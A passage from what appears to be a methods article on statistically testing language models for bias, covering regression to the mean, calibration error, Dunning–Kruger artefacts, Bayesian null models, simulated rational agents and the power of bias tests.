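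Splitting also means more tests. If a researcher tests 40 groups at the 5% level and the model is unbiased toward all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) recommend documenting the choices behind such an evaluation, because some of them influence the results. The choice of groups is one example, since a researcher who tries enough ways of dividing the data will eventually find a gap.

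Some biases exist only in the aggregate. If a man and a woman are equally qualified, choosing the man is defensible, but choosing the man in 70 of 100 such pairs is not, because a fair coin would favor men that often in fewer than one in 20,000 sets of 100 flips. Williams and colleagues found that a model prompted to answer as a member of a group often gave the same stereotyped answer almost every time. Five hundred people from a real population could not all have given the same answer, even though any one of them might have.

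## Random error, regression and overconfidence

Random errors that cancel out over a whole set of answers can still leave a pattern within it. The student with the best score on an exam probably knows a lot and was probably also lucky, so she will tend to score lower on a second exam of the same difficulty. This is regression toward the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme score to score closer to the average on a second, imperfectly related measure. An agent that understands this will make estimates that look biased toward the middle, and it can appear both overconfident and underconfident in a study of its confidence.

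### Why good estimates crowd toward the middle

Suppose that the lines in a test average 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that an agent measures each one with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10 cm. If both distributions are normal, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

estimate = w × observation + (1 − w) × prior mean

A smaller w reduces the effect of measurement error but also shrinks the real differences between lines. If σₚ is the standard deviation of the true lengths and σₙ that of the measurement errors, the average squared error is

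w²σₙ² + (1 − w)²σₚ²

which is smallest when w = σₚ²/(σₚ² + σₙ²). In the example w is 0.5 and the average squared error is 50, compared with 100 for an agent that reports its raw measurements. But the more accurate agent's estimates average 60 cm for a 70 cm line and 40 cm for a 30 cm line. A researcher who took a slope of 1 as the norm would find a slope of 0.5 and call it a bias.

To test whether an agent shrinks its estimates too much, the researcher can plot the true lengths against the estimates instead. With optimal shrinkage the slope is 1, because the lines the agent estimates at 60 cm do average 60 cm. In general the slope is the optimal w divided by the w the agent used, so a slope above 1 means too much shrinkage and a slope below 1 means too little.

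*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on tasks of this kind, using a benchmark called BayesBench. The models estimated the ratio of two line lengths, the position of a marker, the distance between the ends of a maze path, and the length of a conversation. Each prompt included earlier trials, from which a model could learn the usual range. The models' estimates regressed toward the middle of that range, as people's do in similar experiments.

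The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to the prior but did not compare it with the optimal weight, so their results can't show that models shrink their estimates too far toward the prior. They tested whether the weight moved in the right direction when conditions changed. For example, a Bayesian agent should rely more on the prior when an image is blurred. They made five changes in each of three tasks, scoring each change +1 if the weight moved in the right direction and −1 if it moved in the wrong one. If the weights moved at random and independently, a model would average 0, with a standard deviation of 3.9. GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9 and Llama 4 Maverick 10.9, but no other model scored above 6.8, which is less than two standard deviations above the chance average.

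BayesBench has an optimal standard for combining text with an image. On the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 1% of a constant guesser's when it saw only the text and 20% when it saw only the image. If those errors were independent, the image should get a weight of 0.01²/(0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%. GPT-5 Mini gave the image more weight. This is a real departure from the rational standard, but it doesn't concern shrinkage toward the middle.

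### Clock drawings scored too close to the middle

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score clock drawings, which are used to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). Their sample had about 100 drawings for each reference score. Of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 with a reference score of 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. Zhang and colleagues call this central tendency bias.

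Any imperfect rater's average scores would be pulled somewhat toward the middle of the scale, because errors at the ends can only go one way. The researchers also trained a vision model on drawings from the same source. GPT-5's average score rose more slowly with the reference score than the vision model's did, but the slopes differed by only 0.049.

GPT-5 clearly had a high threshold for giving a 0. It gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 true 0s and only 2 of the true 1s. In the signal detection model, those rates imply a d′ of about 1.7. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the most accurate threshold would have identified about 80% of the true 0s and mistaken about 20% of the true 1s for 0s. GPT-5's threshold would be the most accurate if 1s were about eight times as common as 0s. That may be a reasonable prior, since 0s made up less than 1% of the test drawings before the researchers balanced the sample.

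GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings whose true score was 5 and to 26 of those whose true score was 4. Zhang and colleagues argue that since GPT-5 can give a 5, it must be avoiding that score when a drawing deserves it. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 can't tell these 4s from these 5s, in which case a rational rater would score them alike. When the researchers showed it five examples of each score, its accuracy on true 5s rose to 52%, as one would expect if it had not known where the boundary between 4 and 5 was.

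The effect of the prompt's wording is harder to defend as rational. Removing the medical terms cut GPT-5's accuracy on true 5s from 22% to 5%, although the drawings and the scale were the same, so some of the compression depends on wording. The study doesn't show that the remaining compression is greater than optimal, but even optimal compression would make it harder for a clinic to identify the worst drawings.

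### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Two lines of psychological research on confidence once seemed to contradict each other. Researchers who grouped events by objective probability found that people's stated probabilities were too cautious, while those who grouped events by stated probability and counted how often people were right found overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which stated probabilities are true judgements altered by random error.

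A made-up set of 300 weather forecasts shows how this happens. Each cell gives the number of days.

| True chance of rain | Forecast 10% | Forecast 50% | Forecast 90% | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 30 | 0 | 22% |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 30 | 70 | 78% |
| **Average true chance** | 22% | 50% | 78% | |

The forecaster looks underconfident on days when the true chance is 90%, because her average forecast is 78%. But she looks overconfident on days when she forecasts 90%, because it rains only 78% of the time. Over all 300 days, her average forecast and the average true chance are both 50%. Errors like hers could produce the finding that a model is "overconfident when it is most certain", and could also produce the opposite finding from the same answers.

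### The Dunning–Kruger plot

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the claim that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes a logic test from the original study in which people in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th on average.

Suppose people have no idea how they did and their guesses average the 50th percentile whatever their score. The bottom quarter's true average is 12.5, so it overrates itself by 37.5 points, and the top quarter underrates itself by the same amount. If the guesses average 68 instead, the bottom quarter overrates itself by about 56 points and the top quarter underrates itself by about 20. That resembles the original result, in which the top quarter underestimated itself by less than the bottom quarter overestimated itself. The pattern therefore doesn't require unskilled people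 to have worse insight than skilled ones. But regression doesn't explain why the guesses average more than 50.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, studied 665 students in Moscow who predicted their grades halfway through a statistics exam and could earn a bonus point for coming within 3 points. They model a prediction as the actual grade plus random error, restricted to between 0 and 100. They report a near-perfect fit and call the effect a statistical artefact.

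The end points cannot fully explain the observed curve. The gaps between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of about 13 points. With errors of that size, simple clipping would lower the average prediction of a student who scores 80 by only about 0.3 points. To match the curve closely, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the standard deviation of the errors to 29.6. Regression to the mean is a more plausible cause of the rest, because high scorers were partly lucky in ways they could not have predicted.

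Before fitting the model, Magnus and Peresetsky also shifted each year's predictions so that their average equalled the average grade. The model can therefore explain why weak students overestimate themselves more than strong ones, but it can't show whether students as a group are overconfident. In the raw data, each year's average prediction was between 37.5 and 39.3, while the average grade varied from 33.3 to 43.0. On average, students overestimated their grades by 5.2 points in the year with the lowest grades and underestimated them by about 3 points in the other years.

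### Hard questions and the 50% floor

Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect: people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, showed that much of it is built into the usual measure,

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

When a question has two options, a reasoner's confidence in her chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%, since she would switch if she thought the other answer more likely. She must therefore look overconfident by at least 10 points on a set of questions where her accuracy is 40%, and she can't look overconfident on a set where it is 100%.

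Accuracy also appears on both sides of the comparison, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose four groups of people each have a true accuracy of 75% and state 75% confidence, but by luck two groups score 80% and two score 70%. The low scorers look overconfident by 5 points and the high scorers underconfident by 5, so accuracy and overconfidence have a perfect negative correlation. When Juslin and colleagues corrected a large body of published data for both problems, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared.

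### Models that are 20 to 60 points too confident

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models 10,000 yes/no questions generated from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each model also gave the probability that its answer was correct. People answered 2,000 of the questions. The slope in the table is how many points accuracy changes for each point of confidence.

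| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overall gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points | 2.57 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points | 0.67 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points | about 0.5 |

Regression can't create the overall gap, because random errors in confidence cancel out in the average, and the ceiling at 100% can only lower that average. With 10,000 questions, luck would move a model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The 50% floor accounts for at most 15 points of GPT-3.5's 59-point gap and for none of the other models' gaps.

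The choice of questions matters more. Juslin and colleagues found that people look more overconfident on questions selected by researchers than on representative ones, even when the two sets are equally difficult. Automatically generated questions can also be ambiguous. On the 2,000 questions that Sun and colleagues checked by hand, o1's overconfidence fell from 22 points to 15 and GPT-4o's from 30 to 26. People were overconfident by only 4 points on those questions, so the questions can't explain the models' overconfidence. These models were clearly overconfident, although the comparison with people isn't perfectly matched, since the people had a financial reason to report their confidence honestly.

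Sun and colleagues read the slopes as a Dunning–Kruger effect, because the gap between confidence and accuracy grows as a model becomes less confident. o1's predicted accuracy was 86% at 100% confidence and 58% at 90% confidence, so the gap rises from 14 points to 32. Random error in stated confidence can't explain this, because it would push the slope below 1. By the test for shrinkage, o1's slope of 2.77 means that its confidence varies far too little. Its confidence was informative about accuracy but stayed within a narrow range near the top of the scale.

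The human slope, by contrast, is what random error would produce. People were right 81% of the time when they said they were certain and 54% when they said they were guessing. A well-calibrated person who reports her confidence imprecisely would show the same pattern, though Sun and colleagues take it as a sign that people become less biased as they become less certain.

Newer models have also done badly on a different test. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. On 400 questions, a calibrated agent's coverage would almost always be between 92% and 98%.

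The response rule may explain part of this shortfall. The example prompt includes a request for "a 95% confidence interval", which in a survey report normally covers only sampling error. For a survey of 500 people, that is about 4 points either way, however unsure the model is of the percentage. Asking for a range that the model is 95% sure contains the true value would show how much of the shortfall comes from the wording.

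### Do code models show the Dunning–Kruger effect?

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were most overconfident in languages where they performed worst, such as COBOL and Prolog, and weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones. The researchers did not run a null model, and they leave open whether the cause is purely statistical.

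Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% in every language, it always states 75% confidence, and it answers 20 questions per language. Chance alone would make it look about 12 points overconfident in the quarter of languages with the lowest scores. A researcher can remove this effect by using half the questions to rank the languages and the other half to measure overconfidence.

Models surely know Python better than COBOL, so some of the gradient would probably remain. That wouldn't show irrationality, because an agent that is unsure how good it is at COBOL should shrink its confidence toward its average accuracy over all languages. It will then be overconfident in its worst languages and underconfident in its best ones, but its average confidence will match its average accuracy. Weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were overconfident on average, which is better evidence of bias.

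The paper's correlations don't test the claim, because they relate accuracy to the difference between two measures of confidence, one from stated scores and one from asking the model which of two questions it is surer about. That difference *increases* with accuracy. The paper also gives the same correlation of 0.775 and the same p-value, about 0.00000002, for the 37 languages and for the six models. With six data points, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.07.

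### The calibration error of a perfectly calibrated model

Many studies summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0 with infinitely many answers. In a finite sample, luck moves each bin's accuracy above or below its confidence, and the absolute value prevents those differences from cancelling. If a calibrated model's forecasts fall evenly into ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, its expected ECE is

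| Number of forecasts | Expected ECE under perfect calibration |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point |

More bins make the problem worse, because each bin then has fewer answers.

Weather forecasters faced the same difficulty with reliability diagrams, which plot how often an event happened against the forecast probability. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a resampling method that adds "consistency bars" to such a diagram, showing how far the observed frequencies could stray if the forecasts were reliable. The same idea provides a null for the ECE:

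1. Keep the model's stated probabilities.
2. Draw a new outcome for each answer, so that an answer with 80% confidence counts as correct with probability 0.8.
3. Compute the ECE from these simulated outcomes.
4. Repeat several thousand times and compare the real ECE with the simulated ones.

With 1,000 forecasts spread as in the table, a calibrated model would have an ECE above 4 points about one time in seven. Gaps as large as those Sun and colleagues found would never occur. As in a permutation test, the researcher has to keep versions of the same question together.

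### Probabilities that do not add up

Shrinkage can also make probabilities inconsistent with each other. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

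P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Expressions with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, like the upper one, averaged close to zero. Those with one extra plus sign averaged above zero, and those with two extra averaged higher still. People's answers show the same pattern.

The Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement, explains it by shrinkage. The agent has a coherent underlying probability θ but can only consult N random samples from it, for example by recalling or imagining N days. It combines them with a symmetric prior whose strength is β, so its average answer is

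N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

This is the shrinkage formula with w = N/(N + 2β) and a prior mean of 50%. Suppose N = 10, β = 1 and the three underlying probabilities in the lower expression are 30%, 20% and 50%. The agent answers 33.3%, 25% and 50% on average, so the expression averages 8.3 percentage points instead of 0. Each answer is the best one given the samples and the prior, yet together they violate the rules of probability. A total above zero is therefore weak evidence of irrationality in an agent that can rely only on samples.

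The Bayesian Sampler also predicts that repeated answers will vary most when they average about 50%, and Zhu and Griffiths found this in all four models. But a rival theory, in which the agent has no prior and misreads some of its samples, predicts the same averages if the misreading rate is β/(N + 2β). Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't clearly favour either theory. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because one can describe next-word prediction as an implicit form of Bayesian inference. This analogy isn't evidence that models draw samples, and it relies on an assumption about word order that Zhu and Griffiths say may not strictly hold.

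Later work suggests this incoherence is not inevitable. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without reasoning, but modern reasoning models can compute the exact posterior when the problem supplies the necessary probabilities. With code, they can also approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on problems with a hidden cause z, such as whether a news source is careful. Each model estimated P(X) directly and also estimated P(z) and P(X | z) for each value of z. If a model is coherent, Σ P(z)P(X | z) equals its direct estimate. To separate incoherence from noise, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and subtracted the variation between wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 in log-odds,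 and rewording changed their discrepancies by similar amounts. But GLM's discrepancies were scattered around values close to zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while part of Gemini's persisted across wordings. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average discrepancies of less than 2 percentage points.

Most of the persistent errors differed in direction from problem to problem, and the Bayesian Sampler could explain this. Suppose that z has a probability of 80% and that X has a 90% chance with z and a 30% chance without it. If every answer shrinks toward 50% with w = 0.8, the direct answer for X is 72%, while combining the answers for those three probabilities gives 70%. If we swap the 90% and 30%, the direct answer is 44% and the combined one is 46%.

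The theory does worse on problems where X requires several claims to be true together. Shrinkage toward 50% would usually put the direct answer above the combined one, as it was for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But Gemini's direct answers were lower than its combined ones, by 0.32 in log-odds on the versions that described the evidence only in words. Shrinkage toward 50% therefore doesn't explain incoherence in all models, although it may explain it in some. A researcher could test the theory directly by estimating w for each model from simple pairs of events and checking whether it predicts the model's errors on problems like Potash's.

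## Choosing and simulating the rational agent

Most of the null models so far dealt with one source of false bias at a time and needed only a little arithmetic. A real test may combine a bounded scale, an uneven base rate and noisy answers, and their combined effect rarely has a formula. A researcher can instead simulate an unbiased agent, give it the same test as the language model and see what it scores.

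### The procedure

1. List what the agent knows: the contents of the prompt, plus any background facts the researcher is willing to assume.
2. Give the agent a prior over the possible answers.
3. Give it likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence would be if each answer were true.
4. Set the payoff or scoring rule, which fixes what each kind of mistake costs.
5. Choose a response rule, and add response noise if the model's answers vary between runs.
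6. Run the agent through the same prompts as the model, with the same scale, number of repeats and exclusions. If the study drops "unknown" answers, drop the agent's too.
7. Compute the published metric from the agent's answers.
8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 several thousand times, and see where the model's score falls among the agent's scores.
9. Do all this again for every plausible value of anything the researcher had to guess.
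10. Plant a bias of known size in the agent and count how often the test detects it.

Step 8 sometimes needs no simulation. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, counts the prompts that a model refuses only after a change of wording (b) and those it refuses only before (c). One of its scores is |b − c|/(b + c). If the model is unbiased, each of these prompts is equally likely to count toward b or c, so b follows a binomial distribution. With only four such prompts, an unbiased model's average score is 0.375.

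### A worked example

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, compared people with GPT models on a task that is easy to simulate. Two-thirds of the balls in cage A are marked N, and half of those in cage B. The experimenter rolls a die, uses cage A on a 1 or 2 and cage B otherwise, and draws six balls, putting each one back. The participant sees the balls and names the likelier cage. Mu and colleagues model the participant's belief as

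log-odds of A = β₀ + β₁ × log-likelihood ratio + β₂ × log prior odds + calculation error

If Π is the resulting probability of A, and a correct answer is worth 1, the participant answers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2Π)/σ))

where σ is the amount of noise in the choice. A perfect Bayesian has β₀ = 0, β₁ = β₂ = 1 and no noise. Someone who neglects base rates has a β₂ below β₁.

Suppose a researcher uses this task to test a language model for base-rate neglect. In each of 200 questions, four of the six balls are marked N. The balls favour cage A by 1.40 to 1, but the die favours cage B by 2 to 1, so the probability of A is 41% and the best answer is B. The model answers A 64 times. Against a baseline of zero errors, that is a 32% rate of base-rate neglect.

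To find out how much of this is noise, the researcher asks another 200 questions in which the two cages are equally likely and three of the six balls are marked N. Swapping an unmarked ball for an N ball doubles the odds of A, so the correct probability of A is 41%, as in the other questions. But the log prior odds are now zero, so neglecting the prior makes no difference. The model answers A 50 times, or 25%, which implies a σ of about 0.16 if there is no calculation error.

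A rational agent with that much noise also answers A to 50 of the original questions on average, and it reaches 64 or more in only 1.6% of runs. But the 25% is an estimate from 200 answers. If each run first draws a noise level from the range that those answers allow, the share of runs that reach 64 rises to about 6%. The observed 32% is therefore only 7 percentage points above the rational agent's average, and that difference could be due to chance.

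The researcher can then build different amounts of neglect into the agent. The last column gives the chance of finding a difference between the two sets of questions with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Weight on the prior (β₂) | Answers A | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rational) | 25% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 49% | over 99% |
| 0 (ignores the die) | 74% | over 99% |

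The model's 32% corresponds to a weight of about 0.84. The test would reliably detect severe neglect, but it would need about 1,400 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 0.9.

These figures depend on the type of noise. In an older model of the same task, the participant guesses at random on a fixed share of questions, however strong the evidence is. If half the answers are guesses, a rational agent again answers A 25% of the time in both sets, so the null is unchanged, but the test's power is very different. An agent with a weight of 0.8 still thinks B is more likely, so it also answers A 25% of the time, and no number of questions would distinguish it from the rational agent. The same is true of any weight above 0.49.

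The noise might also be greater when the prior is uneven, because the agent has more to calculate. If σ were about 50% larger in the original questions, a rational agent would answer A 32% of the time. The researcher can check this by asking questions with five N balls, which raise the probability of A to 58% and make A the best answer. The original rational agent would wrongly answer B to 26% of these questions, and the noisier one to 33%. An agent with a weight of 0.84 would wrongly answer B to only 20%, because neglecting the prior now favors the correct answer.

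Recent models are unlikely to fail this task. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, but o1 was already close to a perfect Bayesian.

### Agents that know different amounts

A single simulated agent shows how far a participant falls short, and comparing several agents can show why. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines three. In its example, a person sees a temperature forecast and decides whether to salt a parking lot. The person loses 10 points for salting if it doesn't freeze that night, and 100 points for not salting if it does. The chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

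The *rational baseline* is the score of an agent that knows only the prior probability of a freeze, 8%. It therefore never salts and scores −7.96 on average. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an agent that also sees the forecast. It salts on the two riskier forecasts and scores −5.69. The difference of 2.27 points is the value of the information.

The baseline is a stricter standard than random guessing. A person who tossed a coin would score −8.58, so someone could beat chance without looking at a forecast. Comparing the baseline with perfect use of the forecast also reveals weak experiments before anyone runs them. If participants earned $1 plus one cent per point, using the forecast perfectly would raise their pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents per decision, which gives them little reason to read it. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025) used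 this method to plan an auction experiment in which rational use of a chart paid 35% more than ignoring it.

The third agent is the *calibrated* one, which sees only the participant's choices and makes the best use of them. Suppose a woman misunderstands the task and salts only on the two safer forecasts. She scores −11.5, well below the baseline. But the calibrated agent, knowing her habit, could do the opposite of whatever she did and score −5.69, so she must have read the forecasts correctly. Wu and colleagues call the gap between the benchmark and the calibrated agent belief loss. They call the gap between the calibrated agent and the participant optimisation loss, which accounts for all of this woman's loss.

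This division is less reliable when there are few possible answers. A man who reads every forecast correctly but salts only when the risk is 15.9% scores −6.09. The calibrated agent can't improve on that score, because the man's choices don't distinguish the 10.6% forecasts from the safer ones. His excessive tolerance of risk therefore counts as belief loss, although his beliefs are correct. Asking for a probability would avoid this mistake, both for him and for a language model that always names the most likely option.

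Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add an agent that shares one of the participants' faults: it must accept an AI's advice as often as they do, but it picks the best occasions. They applied this method to an experiment on law-school admission questions, in which the original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. People did accept the AI's advice too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

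Guo and colleagues also address the practical problem that a simulated agent can easily know too much. If every case is a unique text, an agent that learns from the study's own data will match each text with its outcome and appear to know every answer. They treat its score as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they sort similar cases into groups, show the agent only each case's group, and use held-out data to check that the groups are not too fine.

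A researcher who simulates enough different agents can locate a loss quite precisely. In *Measure-Observe-Remeasure*, Nanayakkara, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied analysts who had to divide a limited privacy budget between database queries, where a larger share gives a more accurate answer. The analysts lost more by failing to find and report what their queries had revealed than by dividing the budget poorly.

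### When there is no right answer to find

The procedure fails at the first step if a study doesn't meet Hullman and colleagues' condition that participants have enough information to identify the best answer. Their example is an imaginary experiment in which people see election forecasts, win money if their assigned candidate wins a simulated election, and say whether they would vote. Voting costs nothing and has no effect on the simulation, though the instructions don't make this clear. A rational agent has no reason to vote or to abstain, so no pattern of voting can be a mistake.

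Of the 10 studies in the review that met this condition, three did so in only some versions of the task. Another four did not report enough detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 studies judged answers by the same scoring rule they used to reward participants.

When a study meets the condition, a poor score can have four causes. The participant may start from a different prior, misread the evidence, update incorrectly or choose badly given their beliefs. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these. A study that fails the condition can show that one display leads to more accurate decisions than another, but not that the less accurate decisions were unreasonable.

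When participants fill the gaps from general knowledge, the study also tests whether their background beliefs match the researcher's. Hullman and colleagues suggest asking participants for a prediction before showing them the evidence, and including that prediction in the simulated agent's information.

### Controls that need no theory of rationality

In the cage example, the questions with equally likely cages were a matched control. They gave the null value of 25% without any model of how a rational agent thinks, and the simulation was needed only to measure power and test the assumptions about noise. Roytburg and colleagues use the same kind of control when they replace a judge's own bad answer with another model's. Paraphrases serve the same purpose in tests of gender bias.

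Controls therefore take less work than a simulated agent and are less open to dispute, but they test something narrower. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures whether a model is especially sensitive to a detail, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. If gender changes a diagnosis more often than a paraphrase does, someone still has to work out how often gender should change it. It makes sense to run the control first and build a rational agent only if an effect remains and the detail could be evidence.

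### A free prior can excuse anything

A defender of the model can always claim that the model had an unusual prior. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, prove that if participants may understand the experiment in any way, every pattern of behaviour is consistent with Bayesian updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or stubbornness. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves a similar result for information that a person interprets as a message.

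Shmaya and Yariv also show that Bayesian updating makes predictions that can fail if the design restricts what participants can reasonably believe, for example by generating the information during the experiment. Stating the belief that would make a response rational is often enough to judge whether the response is biased. In the cage task, a model that ignores the die is rational only if it believes that the die lands on 1 or 2 half the time.

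Where the design can't fix a parameter, the researcher should estimate it from data other than the answers under test. The noise level in the worked example came from separate questions, and a prior might come from official statistics. Having few parameters also helps. Kayongo and colleagues tried to infer bidders' private costs from their bids, and did far better once they allowed for noisy choices and risk aversion. They estimated a single level of risk aversion for all the bidders, because a separate one for each person risked overfitting and improved the results only slightly.

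Another approach is to take the prior from the model itself. *BASIL* (2025), a test of sycophancy, elicits a model's prior and likelihoods, applies Bayes' rule to them and compares the result with the model's stated posterior. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) also measures whether a model's updates are consistent. In these tests, a hidden prior can't explain away an inconsistent update. But a model that starts out 90% sure that a job applicant is dishonest because of his nationality would pass if it updated correctly from there, so a test of prejudice has to evaluate the prior as well. Filbry and colleagues check both internal consistency and agreement with an externally fixed posterior.

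### What a language model can be assumed to know

People in a laboratory study have at least all read the same instructions, but a language model's answers also depend on what it learned from its training text, which acts as a prior that nobody can write down in full. Researchers disagree about what to include in step 1, and a different choice can mean that an apparent bias counts as a reasonable inference.

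*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models may learn human biases from published experiments in their training text, even though the experiments describe those biases as errors. A model that reproduces such an error may be correctly predicting what a typical person would write. But its answer is still wrong if the user asked for the best choice rather than an imitation of human behaviour. The researcher therefore has to state the norm separately from any explanation of where the model's prior came from.

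One solution is to invent a world that the training text can't describe. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built simulated environments where a model must infer hidden quantities from evidence over several turns. (Ma and colleagues used an unrelated benchmark of the same name.) The correct posterior is known because the researchers wrote the rules. Among the seven models they tested, the larger ones did better, and their updates occasionally matched the posterior. But an invented world contains no real social groups, so good results there provide little evidence about prejudice.

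### Limited computation

Perfect reasoning may be too high a standard for any agent that has limited time or memory. Under resource-rational analysis, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises, an agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the extra effort. By this standard, a quick and slightly wrong answer can be the best one available.

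*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared more than 100,000 moves by professional chess players with those of an engine restricted to roughly human strength. It used a bounded standard because even the best engines can't find the perfect move in most positions. A much stronger engine then evaluated both the human moves and the restricted engine's moves. Departures from the restricted engine's choices made play worse when players were ahead and better when they were behind. Faster moves differed from the engine's more often and were better on average. A departure from a bounded agent's choice is therefore not an error in itself, and a study needs a separate measure of quality.

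The argument from limited computation is weaker for many current language models, because a user can often give them more time or a tool for calculation. It is a reasonable defence of a model that must answer in one word, but a less convincing one for a model that could have run a few lines of code. The limit can also become another free parameter, because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the errors can excuse any of them. The simulated agent's limits should therefore come from the test conditions.

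### When the test finds nothing

A null result may only reflect a weak test. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested whether writing assistants pass gender bias on to students' essays, using about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With samples that small, it could reliably detect only differences above 0.875 standard deviations. It detected the effect of a deliberately biased assistant, which was 1.51 standard deviations, but the difference with a neutral assistant was only 0.22. The paper attributes this null result to insufficient power "rather than absent bias", but the data are equally compatible with no bias. Detecting the planted bias shows only that the test can find a very large one.

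Some metrics have low power even in large samples. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show this for the flip rate, the share of cases in which a yes/no decision changes when the patient's description does. If the probability of "yes" is p₁ before the change and p₂ after it, the expected flip rate is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = average noise rate + (p₂ − p₁)²

The noise rate is how often the decision changes when the researcher repeats an identical prompt. Subtracting it from the flip rate between groups leaves the square of the difference in probability, so small effects almost vanish. Suppose a model recommends a treatment 45% of the time for one group and 55% for another. The noise rate is 49.5% in both groups, and the flip rate between them is 50.5%. With 1,000 cases, sampling error would hide the difference between those two rates, although 100 more patients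 in the second group would get the treatment.

Counting the flips in each direction solves the problem. About 302 decisions would change in the second group's favour and 202 against it, a split that would almost never happen by chance. This test can still miss a bias that favours one group in some cases and the other group in the rest.

The planted bias should also resemble the suspected one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) plants several kinds of bias in simulated LLM judges, including a constant shift, a shift for one group only, a preference for long answers and occasional large errors. A constant shift cancels out when the researcher compares two groups, so a test could pass a check that uses one and still fail to detect favouritism.

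### Noise can do harm too

Bellibatlu and colleagues twice gave a clinical agent an identical description of a patient with signs of heart damage. It recommended intensive care only once. A patient who misses intensive care by chance is as badly off as one who misses it because of prejudice. Over ten runs of 16 invented cases, 8.7% of paired decisions disagreed, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

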